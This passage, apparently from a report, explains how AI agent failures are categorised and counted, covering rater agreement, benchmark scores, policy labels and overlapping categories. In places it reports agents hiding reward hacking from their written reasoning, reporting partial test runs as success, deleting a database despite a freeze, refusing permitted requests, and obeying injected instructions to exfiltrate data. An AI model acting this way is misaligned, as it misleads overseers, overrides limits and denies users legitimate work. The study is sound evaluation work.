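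That is surprising, because the experts had used TRAIL's categories. A possible explanation is that the derived categories describe narrower behaviours, which a model can match to a passage in the trace more easily than a broad heading like "context handling failures".

However, both figures concern only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures. At the level of TRAIL's 20 categories, agreement with the experts was about 0.34. Part of the shortfall may come from converting the derived categories to TRAIL's, since they were not designed to match one for one. The result also depends on how the panel's votes are combined. The 0.682 comes from counting a label if at least one of the four models assigned it. Requiring two models lowers kappa to 0.500, and requiring three lowers it to 0.307. When the models quoted evidence and discussed their labels, kappa reached 0.725 with two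 votes required.

A developer could therefore reasonably use such labels to say that an agent fails more often in planning than in reasoning, but a person would need to check a claim that it misread a tool's output exactly 30 times.

### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

AdaMAST needs traces, but most published benchmark results come without them. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) tries to recover some of the missing detail from the results alone. Saban reasons that two tasks probably demand something similar if the same models fail both, even if one is about chemistry and the other about arithmetic.

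Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, recorded which of 18 models passed each one, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. He represented each task by its 18 pass-or-fail entries, plus a small weight for its wording. More than half of the entries were missing because 12 of the models had results for only three of the benchmarks, so he filled each gap with that model's average. Clustering software sorted the tasks into 25 groups, and GPT-5.4 named each group from five examples. About 87% of the groups included tasks from more than one benchmark.

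These groups are based on which models failed, not on what the models did, so they are not failure categories in the sense used here. This method would treat agents A and B as identical if they failed the same 30 tasks, even if they failed in different ways.

The method is meant to find a model's weak areas from a small sample of tasks spread across the groups. To test it, Saban left out one model, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and ran the left-out model on such a sample. He then ranked the groups from weakest to strongest and compared this ranking with the one from the full results. He measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

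With 50 tasks, the grouped sample had a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a random sample. If there are no ties, this means about 90% of pairs were in the right order with the grouped sample and 67% with the random one.

The advantage depends heavily on the budget:

| Way of choosing tasks | 25 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.21 | 0.54 ± 0.13 |
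| Spread across benchmarks | 0.24 ± 0.15 | 0.64 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.07 |
| Spread across the groups | 0.33 ± 0.21 | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.11 |

With 25 tasks, the groups give almost no advantage over chance, and with 100 tasks, spreading the sample across the six benchmarks works as well as using the groups. The test also favours the groups, because they define the ranking that every method is meant to recover.

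The 0.81 figure is for ranking one model's weak areas. The groups work badly for ranking models against each other. When 25 tasks were chosen using the groups, the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.60 with the true one, compared with 0.72 for 25 chosen at random. A sample that covers every kind of weakness has to include small, unusual groups, and these distort an overall average.

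The names of the groups are less reliable than the groups themselves. When a second model named the 15 groups in an earlier version, its choice of failure type agreed with GPT-5.4's at a kappa of only 0.25. All four disagreements were over whether a group showed faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, which is hard to tell from a wrong answer alone.

All four recent models failed 453 of the 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and 356 of the 500 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, although recent models normally do well on both. The most likely explanation is that the scoring software rejected many correct answers, in which case some of the largest groups reflect a broken test and not a weakness of any model. An average score would only have looked low. Seeing which models failed which tasks makes the problem much easier to spot, and this may be one of the better uses of the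 method.

### When one count misleads

A developer who tracks a single category can mistake a change in how a failure looks for a change in how often it happens. In October 2026, Google reported an example involving reward hacking, or taking unintended shortcuts to a high score.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any product, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure can stop writing about its shortcuts while still taking them. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training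 process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in hacking terms.

Suppose that the model hacked 100 times at the start and that the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. Searching the reasoning for telltale words would have shown hacking falling by more than half while it was rising. Counting the openly discussed hacks would have been more accurate but would still have shown a fall. The growth shows up only if someone examines the solutions as well as the reasoning and counts silent and open hacks separately.

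A rate can also mislead because of its denominator. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. It is therefore neither the share of all questions that the model got wrong nor the share of its answers that were wrong.

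Take two invented models and 1,000 questions:

| | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong | 200 | 320 |
| Declined | 200 | 480 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 32% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 25% | 62% |

Model D has the lower hallucination rate, but it is more likely to answer a question wrongly, and most of its answers are wrong. The rate can even rise as a model improves. If model C learns the answers to 100 questions that it used to decline, it gives no more wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 67%.

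Artificial Analysis's choice is sensible, because dividing by all questions would reward a model for knowing more, even if it still guessed whenever it didn't know the answer. The firm's rate isolates how a model behaves when it doesn't know, as a behavioural category should. But users can't tell from it how often to expect a false answer.

### What scores do better

Benchmark scores are easy to compare because every system gets the same tasks and the same checker. Failure counts are comparable only if everyone uses the same categories, and AdaMAST gives up this comparability to gain detail. If two companies each derive their own taxonomy and share 14% of the categories, most of their counts can't be compared.

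Scores also make trends easier to follow. If the tasks and the checker stay the same, a rise from 60% to 70% means the same thing in March as in November. In the mathematics experiment, AdaMAST reduced the derived taxonomy from 36 categories to 16 during the redesign. If the count for one category doubles after such a revision, the system may be failing more often, or the category may have absorbed another one.

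If the checker is reliable, error bars for a benchmark score can be calculated from just the number of tasks and the number solved. The same formula works for a category count. In the opening example, it gives 17% to 33% for agent B's 24 false reports and 3% to 12% for agent A's 6. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the agents is unlikely to be luck. But the ranges don't account for the rater's mistakes. If a rater wrongly sees a false report in 5% of the runs that contain none, agent A gets about five extra cases, which nearly doubles its count. Overlapping categories can distort the rates further.

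A score loses these advantages when its checker is a model that can be fooled. In another of Saban's experiments, agents received instructions that would have sent private data out of a test environment. For one family of attacks, a model acting as judge found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied in all 30 runs. The true success rate was zero, because the agent had described the harmful script or written it out as a rehearsal without running it, and the environment's records showed no network commands. For another family, the judge found no successful attacks in 30 runs but had missed real breaches in 30% of them, where the records showed that the agent had run network commands.

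### How to report both together

A benchmark report should give the score with the number of tasks, the number of runs and a margin of error. It should also count each failure category out of all runs, including those that passed, because many of Claude Code's misreported tests were in passing runs. For each category, it should name the rater and say how closely the rater agrees with people. Where a failure can be open or hidden, as with reward hacking, the report should show the two counts side by side.

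A company could keep comparisons possible by using a short fixed list of broad categories for all its systems and adding derived categories for each system separately. Cemri and colleagues found a 50% overlap at the broad level, which suggests that such a list would be useful in many domains, even though most detailed categories would not carry over.

Applied to one repeat of the Claude Code experiment, a report of this kind would look like this, with 95% ranges in brackets:

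| Out of 50 sessions | No taxonomy | MAST | Derived categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task solved | 30 (46–72%) | 34 (54–79%) | 35 (56–81%) |
| Partial test run reported as success | 21 (29–56%) | 17 (22–48%) | 23 (33–60%) |
| Changes to unrelated files | 7 (7–26%) | 1 (0–10%) | 4 (3–19%) |

With derived categories, the agent solved five more tasks than with no taxonomy and misreported its tests slightly more often. The ranges are wide enough that both differences may be due to chance, and GPT-5 labelled each session in a single call. These results give a team a weak reason to adopt the derived categories for a higher score, and no reason yet to adopt them for more honest reports. A team that mainly wants honest reports would do better to have a person check the 23 flagged sessions before changing anything.

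## How do failure categories work together with policy labels?

A policy label and a failure category each give an investigator information that the other leaves out. The policy label "privacy" can cover both an agent that emails a customer's file to a stranger and an agent that refuses to show a customer their own file. The failure category "sent to the wrong recipient" separates the first case from the second, but it doesn't show whether the agent sent a lunch menu or a medical record.

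### Who writes policy labels

Many policy labels come from companies' own usage policies, which list what their models must not produce or help with. Qwen3Guard, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that checks text for unsafe content, uses eight categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violation (reprinted in Li, Luo and colleagues, *ATBench*, 2026).

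Industry groups also write policy labels. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, publishes AILuminate, which grades chat models on 12 hazard categories. These are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy, specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice) and sexual content. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities, says the list focuses on activities that are usually illegal. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and kept the 12 categories, which MLCommons was still using in early 2026.

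A model's AILuminate grade depends on how many of its responses break the rules, compared with a reference system. A grade of "Very good" means fewer than half as many violations as the reference. The benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time, so it leaves out bias, which may only show over many exchanges, and anything an agent does with tools. MLCommons has a separate group working on a reliability standard for agents, according to *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

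Researchers have also tried to combine the lists. AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, draws on eight government policies and 16 company policies. It has 314 categories under four headings: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

Lists of policy labels differ partly because their writers answer to different people. Qwen3Guard's list includes "politically sensitive topics", which AILuminate's does not, while AILuminate's includes defamation. A company that switches between them could therefore report more or fewer violations even if its model hasn't changed.

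Lists of subjects also have gaps, and people who use a list at work may not notice them. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 practitioners at Apple who worked on safety and policy for generative AI. The practitioners first looked for gaps in a list of harm categories from their own work. Four pointed out flaws in its design, such as overlapping categories, and four found no gaps. They then used a tool that shows 400 test messages and a model's summaries of them on a map, with similar cases close together, and lets users define new categories and attach if-then rules to them. All 12 found gaps with the tool. One practitioner realised that a summary of a threatening message shouldn't hide the threat, because the recipient may need to know about it, and wrote a rule to show a warning instead of blocking the summary.

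The practitioners always used the tool second, so extra time and practice may explain some of the improvement. Of the 31 new categories they defined, 18 were kinds of harm, such as animal cruelty, and 11 were sensitive topics, such as the debate over gun rights. Looking at real cases helped them extend a list of subjects, but few of their categories described how a model behaves.

### Reading the two together

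Suppose a company reviews 90 failures of its office agent and gives each one a failure category and a policy label.

| What the agent did | Privacy | Payments | Medical advice | Copyright | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported a check it never ran | 11 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 42 |
| Sent material to the wrong recipient | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Obeyed an instruction hidden in a document | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
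| Refused a permitted request | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 46 | 18 | 14 | 12 | 90 |

In each of the four subjects, the agent reported a similar number of checks it never ran. That suggests a general repair, such as software that compares the agent's reports with the log of what it ran. Training the agent on privacy rules would probably do little to prevent these false reports.

The failures in the privacy column need several fixes. Checking each recipient against the customer's record would catch misdirected files. To guard against hidden instructions, the company could stop the agent from sending data out once it has read an outside document. Fixing the refusals requires a clearer rule about what customers may see, and a stricter privacy policy might well make them worse.

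Privacy accounts for half of the failures, so a manager who saw only the column totals might hand the whole problem to the privacy team. The row totals alone don't show that 12 of the 16 hidden-instruction cases involved personal data, which may create a legal duty to report them.

The company also needs to know how many tasks the agent handled in each subject. If the agent handled about 1,000 in each, it falsely reported checks in roughly 1% of tasks in every subject, and the general repair looks right. If only 90 tasks concerned copyright, the nine false reports there make a rate of 10%, and the company should find out what is different about copyright work.

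The same table can show whether the two axes are statistically independent. If they were, each cell would be close to its row total times its column total, divided by the overall total of 90. For false checks that concern privacy, this gives 42 × 46 / 90, or about 21, but the table has 11, so the axes are related in these figures. They are still worth recording separately, because the company can't tell what the agent did from the subject of the failure alone.

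### Separate axes for separate questions

ATBench extends this approach to three axes. It is a set of 1,000 synthetic agent runs, 497 of them unsafe, for testing whether models can recognise and diagnose unsafe behaviour. Li and colleagues give each unsafe run one of 8 risk sources, one of 14 failure categories and one of 10 harms. In one run, a user asks an agent to pay $150 to a supplier. A tool returns account details that list a different company as the holder, and the agent pays anyway. The risk source is corrupted tool feedback, the failure category is failure to validate a tool's output, and the harm is financial.

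ATBench has no axis for policy labels, and some are among its failure categories. For instance, "Generation of harmful or offensive content" is defined by subject matter, covering hate speech, sexual material and politically sensitive material. A developer who sees more failures in that category knows roughly what the agent wrote about but not what went wrong in the run.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, classify the broken rule separately from the behaviour. StepSafe is a monitor, a model that checks each action an agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask a question or stop it. Its training data has four axes: 12 kinds of broken rule, 10 process mistakes, 10 harms and 8 sources. Gu and colleagues call the broken rule the "failure" and the process mistake the "fault", so their "failure" is closer to a policy label than to a failure category as defined here.

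The Replit deletion shows why the separation is useful. The broken rule would be "authorization", because the agent acted outside what Lemkin had allowed. The process mistake would be "constraint application" if the agent disregarded the freeze, or "state tracking" if it wrongly believed that the database was already empty. Better handling of standing instructions might fix a constraint application mistake but not a state tracking one. If the trace doesn't show which mistake occurred, the label "unknown" is better than a guess, and StepSafe's instructions allow it.

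Gu and colleagues also used their axes much as a company might use the table above. They grouped the monitor's errors by broken rule and source, looked for categories with too few examples, and had a model write 512 new unsafe runs to fill the gaps, each with a harmless counterpart. After training on these, the monitor missed fewer violations and blocked less harmless work. This is good evidence that the labels help find gaps in training data, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, since one model proposed them and another checked them, and people might have chosen different ones.

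### Are the axes independent?

Li and colleagues call their three axes "orthogonal" but report no test of this. Their worked examples support the claim in the sense that a run's label on one axis doesn't determine its label on another. Three of the example runs share the failure category of giving inaccurate or unverified information, but each had a different source. One led to an unfair refusal of funding, another to dangerous advice about taking potassium with a blood-pressure drug, and the third to an unverified regulatory alert. Harm to health followed from four different failure categories.

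The definitions are less separate. Both taxonomies contain categories that nearly repeat a category on another axis:

| Taxonomy | Category | Near-twin on another axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench | Source: the agent's own failures, including flawed reasoning | Failure category: flawed planning or reasoning |
| ATBench | Failure category: unauthorised disclosure of information | Harm: privacy and confidentiality |
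| ATBench | Failure category: wasteful execution | Harm: loss of function or opportunity, including wasted resources |
| StepSafe | Broken rule: fair treatment | Harm: fairness |
| StepSafe | Broken rule: misleading claims about status | Process mistake: misstating an outcome |

In these cases the second label adds almost nothing. StepSafe defines a breach of fair treatment as treating someone unjustly and the harm to fairness as "unjust treatment", so a rater who chooses one has in effect chosen the other.

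ATBench's own counts couldn't establish whether its three axes are independent. The axes allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, more than twice the number of unsafe runs. Li and colleagues also chose a source, a failure category and a harm for each run before a model wrote it, so any pattern in the counts could reflect their choices. Testing independence properly would take a large sample of real incidents.

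Their audit allows a rough check on whether labelling errors are independent. Five reviewers went through every run and corrected 64 sources, 67 failure categories and 34 harms. If errors on the three axes were unrelated, these 165 corrections would have affected about 148 runs, but they affected only 129, so errors tended to occur together in the same runs. This may be because raters must pick the labels that fit the "main causal chain", so someone who misjudges the chain is likely to get several labels wrong. Another possible reason is that some runs were badly written.

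The failure category is the least reliable of ATBench's three labels, although it's the one a developer most needs when choosing a repair. Three annotators labelled 50 unsafe runs and matched the audited label 84.7% of the time for the source, 84.7% for the harm and 67.3% for the failure category. GPT-5.4 scored 33.6%, 30.2% and 13.5% respectively.

### Starting from the rules

In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) take the opposite approach. Their method accepts any written policy, such as a regulation or a company's rulebook, and returns a profile of how well a model complies with it.

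Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how each company wants its models to behave. Three models then classified each obligation by whether an AI assistant could keep or break it in a single response or tool call, and 489 were accepted by a majority. Rhodes and Singer set aside 88 of these because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content, and included 397 of the rest in the test.

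Each model under test faced four prompts per rule: a direct request, a request within a scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial attempt to make it break the rule. A judge model scored each response 0 for compliance, 0.5 for a marginal case and 1 for a violation, and left out responses that didn't engage with the prompt. The compliance score is

compliance = 1 − (sum of weight × average violation) / (sum of weights)

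The weight is 5 for rules with words like "must" and 1.5 for rules with words like "should". Suppose a model breaks a "must" rule in one of four prompts and a "should" rule in all four. Its score is 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1) / 6.5, or about 0.58. The profile includes separate scores for each type of document and how far they drop from direct to adversarial requests.

GPT-4o, an old model by then, broke the hard rules of OpenAI's own Model Spec in 58 of 160 tests, or 36.2%. It broke 70.7% of those rules at least once, a much higher figure because each rule had up to four tests and one violation was enough to count. Two Claude models broke the same hard rules in about 19% of tests. The main judge was also a Claude model, but judges from Google and OpenAI ranked the tested models in almost the same order. The violation rates are less certain because they varied by judge. On a smaller sample,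 GPT-4o's rate was 35.0% with the main judge and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two.

The panel that selected the rules accepted 68.0% of the obligations in the AI companies' documents but only 25.4% of those in financial conduct regulation. Much of the law binds a firm and not its AI system. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and one response isn't enough to establish whether a provider has done so. A compliance profile can therefore leave out much of the law that applies to a product. The selection was also imperfect. An expert who reviewed a sample would have kept 77% of the rules the panel accepted and 37% of those it rejected.

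This approach is more useful than a general list of failures for a bank that has to follow a particular rulebook, because it starts with the bank's obligations and shows which ones the model breaks under pressure. It doesn't show how the model breaks them. For example, a rule might require an assistant to tell users it is an AI when they ask. One model might claim to be human and another might change the subject. Both break the rule and could get the same score, but the bank would probably fix them differently. To tell them apart, it would need to read the violating responses and assign failure categories, which it could do without running the tests again.

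### Are policy labels enough?

A regulator could reasonably object that policy labels are enough, since regulators enforce rules and don't fine a company for an agent repeating a step. If an agent sends out patient records, the patients lose their privacy whether the agent misread an address or obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page.

This is a good argument for using policy labels to decide whether a violation occurred, how serious it was and who must be told. Policy labels may also be enough when the only remedy is to block a piece of text. For example, a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents has to recognise the subject, regardless of why the model wrote them.

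Enforcement usually requires the company to stop the violation from happening again, so it needs to know what the agent did. It also needs to detect the violation, which filters for forbidden subjects do poorly when the system is an agent. On ATBench, Qwen3Guard flagged only two of the 497 unsafe runs (0.4%), and Llama Guard 3, a similar filter from Meta, flagged 3.8%. Qwen3Guard's standard instructions limit it to judging the assistant's last response, so it may miss a bad payment made three steps earlier. These filters were built for chat, and their low scores here don't mean they filter chat badly. AgentDoG, a model trained on agent runs, caught 88.9% of the unsafe runs but also flagged about 60% of the safe ones.

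Policy labels can also hide excessive caution. In BMMS, a model that declines every request commits no violations, and declining selectively can even raise a model's score because the score excludes refusals. Rhodes and Singer tested this by counting every refusal on the Model Spec as a violation. The scores of GPT-4o and the two Claude models fell by only 1.3 to 2.9 points, so refusals don't explain their results, but a model that refuses more often could gain a lot from the exclusion. Gu and colleagues found a related problem in training. When they taught their monitor only about violations, the share of safe runs it left undisturbed fell from 79.1% to 77.1%. The share rose to 80.0% after they added lessons from the monitor's own false alarms.

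The objection also relies on too sharp a division between failure categories and policy labels, because some policy rules are about behaviour. If a company's policy forbids an agent from reporting a check it never ran, the failure category and the policy label are the same. Failure categories can also show where such a rule is missing. For example, the 61 Claude Code sessions in which the agent ran only some of the tests but reported overall success fit none of AILuminate's 12 categories, so a company using only those categories would have had no label for them.

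## What happens when categories overlap and raters disagree?

Many failures fit more than one category. If a taxonomy allows only one label per failure, it needs a rule for choosing between categories, and that rule can affect the counts more than any real difference between AI systems. Disagreement between raters is a separate problem. It can occur even when categories never overlap, for example if one rater is stricter about what counts as a false report, and raters can agree perfectly about categories that do overlap.

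### Four kinds of overlap

Sometimes one category contains another. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several language models worked on the same question over several rounds. One of their categories is "persistent wrong framing after correction", where the models keep misreading the problem after a correction has appeared. It contains four narrower categories, such as "ignored or weakly adopted correction", and any debate with a narrower label also has the broader one. The broader label applies to 1,993 debates, but the four narrower counts add up to 2,365 because one debate can have several narrower labels. The overlap is harmless as long as nobody adds counts from different levels or treats the narrower counts as separate debates.

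One failure can also lead to another. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three small language models on tasks that involved calling weather tools. Each model was tested at six levels of quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. One model often put the tool's name in the wrong field of its request. The software rejected the request, which counted as a formatting failure. Because the tool never ran, the trace lacked a required call, which also counted as a tool-use failure. Prejzner calls this "One defect, two tags". When software automatically repaired the malformed requests, five of six affected tasks passed, although these used only three different prompts.

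Two failures can occur in one trace without either leading to the other. In the debates, agents often agreed on an answer too early and also kept a wrong framing. Pitre and colleagues compared debates where one of these failures had occurred with debates that had reached the same round without it. The other failure was about as likely to appear later in both groups, with a ratio close to 1. The two failures may still share a cause, but this result gives developers no reason to expect that preventing early agreement would also prevent wrong framing. By contrast, agents were 2.79 times as likely to ignore a tool's result after they had agreed too early.

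The remaining kind of overlap comes from a vague definition. Pitre and colleagues define "answer drift" as an answer that changes over the rounds without a clear reason in the evidence, and they list it under failures of consensus. But they also treat it as a failure of recovery if the agents had a correct answer and later discussion led them to abandon it. A rater has to judge what role the change played in the debate, and two careful raters could disagree.

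Readers sometimes have to study a trace closely to tell which kind of overlap it contains. In one of Prejzner's traces, a model had to average two temperatures for Helsinki and convert the result to Fahrenheit. It put the name of the conversion tool in the wrong field twice, then did the conversion itself and wrote that 3.0°C is 36°F, when it is 37.4°F. The model may have done the arithmetic itself only because the tool hadn't run. If so, the formatting mistake led to the arithmetic one, even though the two look unrelated.

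### How the order of tests changes the counts

Suppose 30 of 100 failures fit only category A, 20 fit only category B and 50 fit both. A single-label classifier tests for one category at a time and stops at the first match.

| Rule | Labelled A | Labelled B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test for A first | 80 | 20 |
| Test for B first | 30 | 70 |
| Allow both labels | 80 | 70 |

A is four times as common as B under one order and less than half as common under the other. Switching the order moves all 50 failures that fit both categories from one category to the other, so each category's share changes by the size of the overlap.

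Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found almost exactly this pattern in real data. Twelve models solved school-level maths problems in 11 languages, and 1,546 of the 2,316 usable attempts failed. A model rater, Claude Sonnet 5, then looked for evidence of three failure categories in each attempt:

- **Compositional collapse:** the model notices a required part of the problem but later drops or misapplies it.
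- **Reasoning drift:** the early steps are correct, but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest.
- **Format instability:** the output breaks a required format.

Failures without evidence for any of the first three categories went into a fourth. The rater could find evidence for several categories in one attempt, but a classifier then assigned only one label, checking for collapse first. Collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models.

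However, 775 of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for both collapse and drift. A model that works out a quantity correctly but leaves it out of the last step can meet both definitions. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models. Across the six possible orders of the three tests, the share for collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and the share for drift from 14.9% to 64.7%. Both ranges span about 50 percentage points, which is the size of the overlap. Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the dominant failure.

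The order in which categories are tested can reverse a comparison between models. With collapse tested first, Neural-Chat-7b had the highest share of collapse among the 12 models, at 90.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the second lowest, at 62.5%. But 72.3% of Neural-Chat's failures had evidence for several categories, compared with 10.9% of Sonnet's. Testing for drift first therefore cuts Neural-Chat's share of collapse to about 18% and Sonnet's only to 51.6%, the highest of the 12. Sonnet was also the rater, so its low overlap may partly reflect how it rates its own outputs.

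Weak models account for only part of the overlap. Four of the 12 models solved fewer than 10% of the problems and produced almost half of the failures. Without those four, 38.7% of the remaining failures still had evidence for more than one category.

Prejzner had the same problem with Llama-PLLuM-8B, a model adapted for Polish. The classifier checked for a wrong final answer first, and it labelled 130 of the model's 140 failures as arithmetic. Only 39 of the 140 fit a single category, and reversing the order of the checks would have relabelled the other 101 (72%). Prejzner therefore stopped relying on single labels for this model and counted every tag. In the least compressed version, tags for wrong content outnumbered tags for bad formatting by 74 to 29. These counts don't depend on the order of the checks, and they support the more modest conclusion that the model usually produced well-formed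 requests but got the task itself wrong.

### When a rater agrees on the answer but not the category

Changing the order of the tests doesn't show whether the original labels were right. Beesetty asked one native speaker of each of the 11 languages to help judge 179 of the attempts. The speakers first decided whether the answer was correct. If it wasn't, they decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it, which is the plain-language definition of collapse.

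On whether the answer was correct, the people and the model rater had a kappa of 0.932. Their judgements of collapse, on the 142 answers that the people considered wrong, were very different:

| | Person: collapse | Person: not collapse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model rater: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Model rater: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so observed agreement is 0.507. Chance agreement comes from the totals:

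(94/142 × 52/142) + (48/142 × 90/142) = 0.242 + 0.214, or about 0.457

Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. Here it is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.093 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The raters agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In 56 of the disagreements, the model rater marked collapse and the person didn't, while the reverse happened in only 14.

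A kappa this low could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that one rater is applying it differently from everyone else. To find out which, Beesetty had a second group of native speakers judge the same 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. They marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups agreed 101 times, for a kappa of 0.659. Of the 20 disagreements, 9 went in one direction and 11 in the other. Neither group had a kappa above 0.094 with the model rater on these answers.

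The human raters probably agreed because they were answering the same narrow question. Both groups had a short definition, one example (a quantity that a model computes but omits from the final step) and a choice of yes, no or unclear. The shared example may have led them all to the same narrow reading, so the result doesn't show that people given a different example would agree as well. The result also excludes the hardest cases, the 21 answers marked unclear. Kappa falls to 0.467 if these count as "collapse" and is 0.650 if they count as "not collapse".

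### Rewording the instructions

The model rater's instructions differed from the people's in four ways. They:

- defined collapse more broadly, to include details that the model had invented as well as ones it had noticed
- asked the rater to search every attempt for evidence of each failure category, instead of asking one yes-or-no question about wrong answers
- included no example
- told the rater to judge against the reference answer

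Beesetty gave the same model the human raters' instructions word for word. On the 106 answers where both the model and the human raters gave a definite label, the model's kappa with the second group of raters rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the 0.659 between the two human groups. The model labelled 44.3% of these answers as collapse, compared with 40.5% to 42.1% of the human raters' 121 answers. The kappa between the model's new labels and its earlier ones was only 0.197.

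This is strong evidence that the instructions caused most of the disagreement, because the model and the answers stayed the same. It doesn't show which of the four differences mattered most, so a developer who wants to fix another rater wouldn't know which one to copy. The new instructions also let the model mark cases as unclear, which it did for 15 of the 121 answers. Leaving those out may make its agreement look higher than it would be across all 121.

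Pitre and colleagues found a similar effect. Communication failures appeared in 34.6% of successful debates but only 18.4% of failed ones. Most of the extra cases were minor, such as agents accepting weak reasoning without much challenge. The researchers had instructed a model to list any errors it could support with evidence in successful debates, but to describe what had gone wrong in failed ones. They therefore interpret only the large gaps between the two groups.

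Comparing several model raters wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem in Beesetty's study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.348 with the original rater on the 142 answers but no more than 0.090 with either group of people. Two models can partly agree because both were given the same misleading instructions. Another model, Qwen2.5-32b, found collapse in only 13.2% of the answers and did not agree with any of the other raters.

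A human check can also mislead if it covers only easy cases. When human ratings were in for the first six languages, the human raters and the model rater had used the collapse label at nearly the same rate (58.6% and 62.1%), but these were the languages in which the models performed best.

### A translation error that looked like a model failure

Across all 142 wrong answers, the model rater found collapse 1.81 times as often as the human raters did. Nearly all of the excess came from Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, which have less training data. Beesetty read the problems behind the excess and found that much of it had an explanation other than the rater being too harsh in these languages.

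Bengali and Telugu appeared in only one round of the test, which had two problems. In the original English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots". The reference answer therefore counts all 702 of his puppies and 99 others as spotted, which is 801 of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so only the 99 others have spots and the answer is 11%.

In the Bengali transcripts, the models answered 11%, which is correct for the question they received, but the benchmark marked it wrong. The model rater then labelled the mismatch as collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese attempts at these problems, while the two groups of human raters did so in 4 and 8. One rater in the second group volunteered that the model had treated Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted "because spots were not mentioned".

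No model solved either problem in Bengali or Chinese, although the three strongest solved more than 67% of all their problems. As with the Python exercises in Saban's collection, a failure shared by every model pointed to a faulty test. An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation had missed this error because all the numbers were present. It had caught a different error in a Chinese translation, which said that every apartment in five buildings was vacant, rather than eight in each building, and so changed the answer from 40 to 500.

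Outside the round with the puppies, the model rater found collapse only 1.17 times as often as the people did, though kappa was still just 0.180. The translation error explains much of the excess in the pooled figures, but not why the rater and the people so often labelled different answers as collapse.

### Agreement in other studies

People can apply several overlapping labels at once with reasonable consistency. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) classified failures of AI systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Two raters could assign more than one of nine categories to each failed run. On 60 runs, kappa averaged 0.71 across the categories and ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

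That figure probably overstates agreement somewhat. The raters discussed their labels and revised the categories, and the researchers then converted the original labels to the revised categories before calculating kappa. When the raters later labelled all the failed runs, the average kappa was 0.65, which better reflects how well the finished categories work. Agreement also varied between categories, so a reader can trust a count from the category with a kappa of 0.90 more than one from the category with 0.57.

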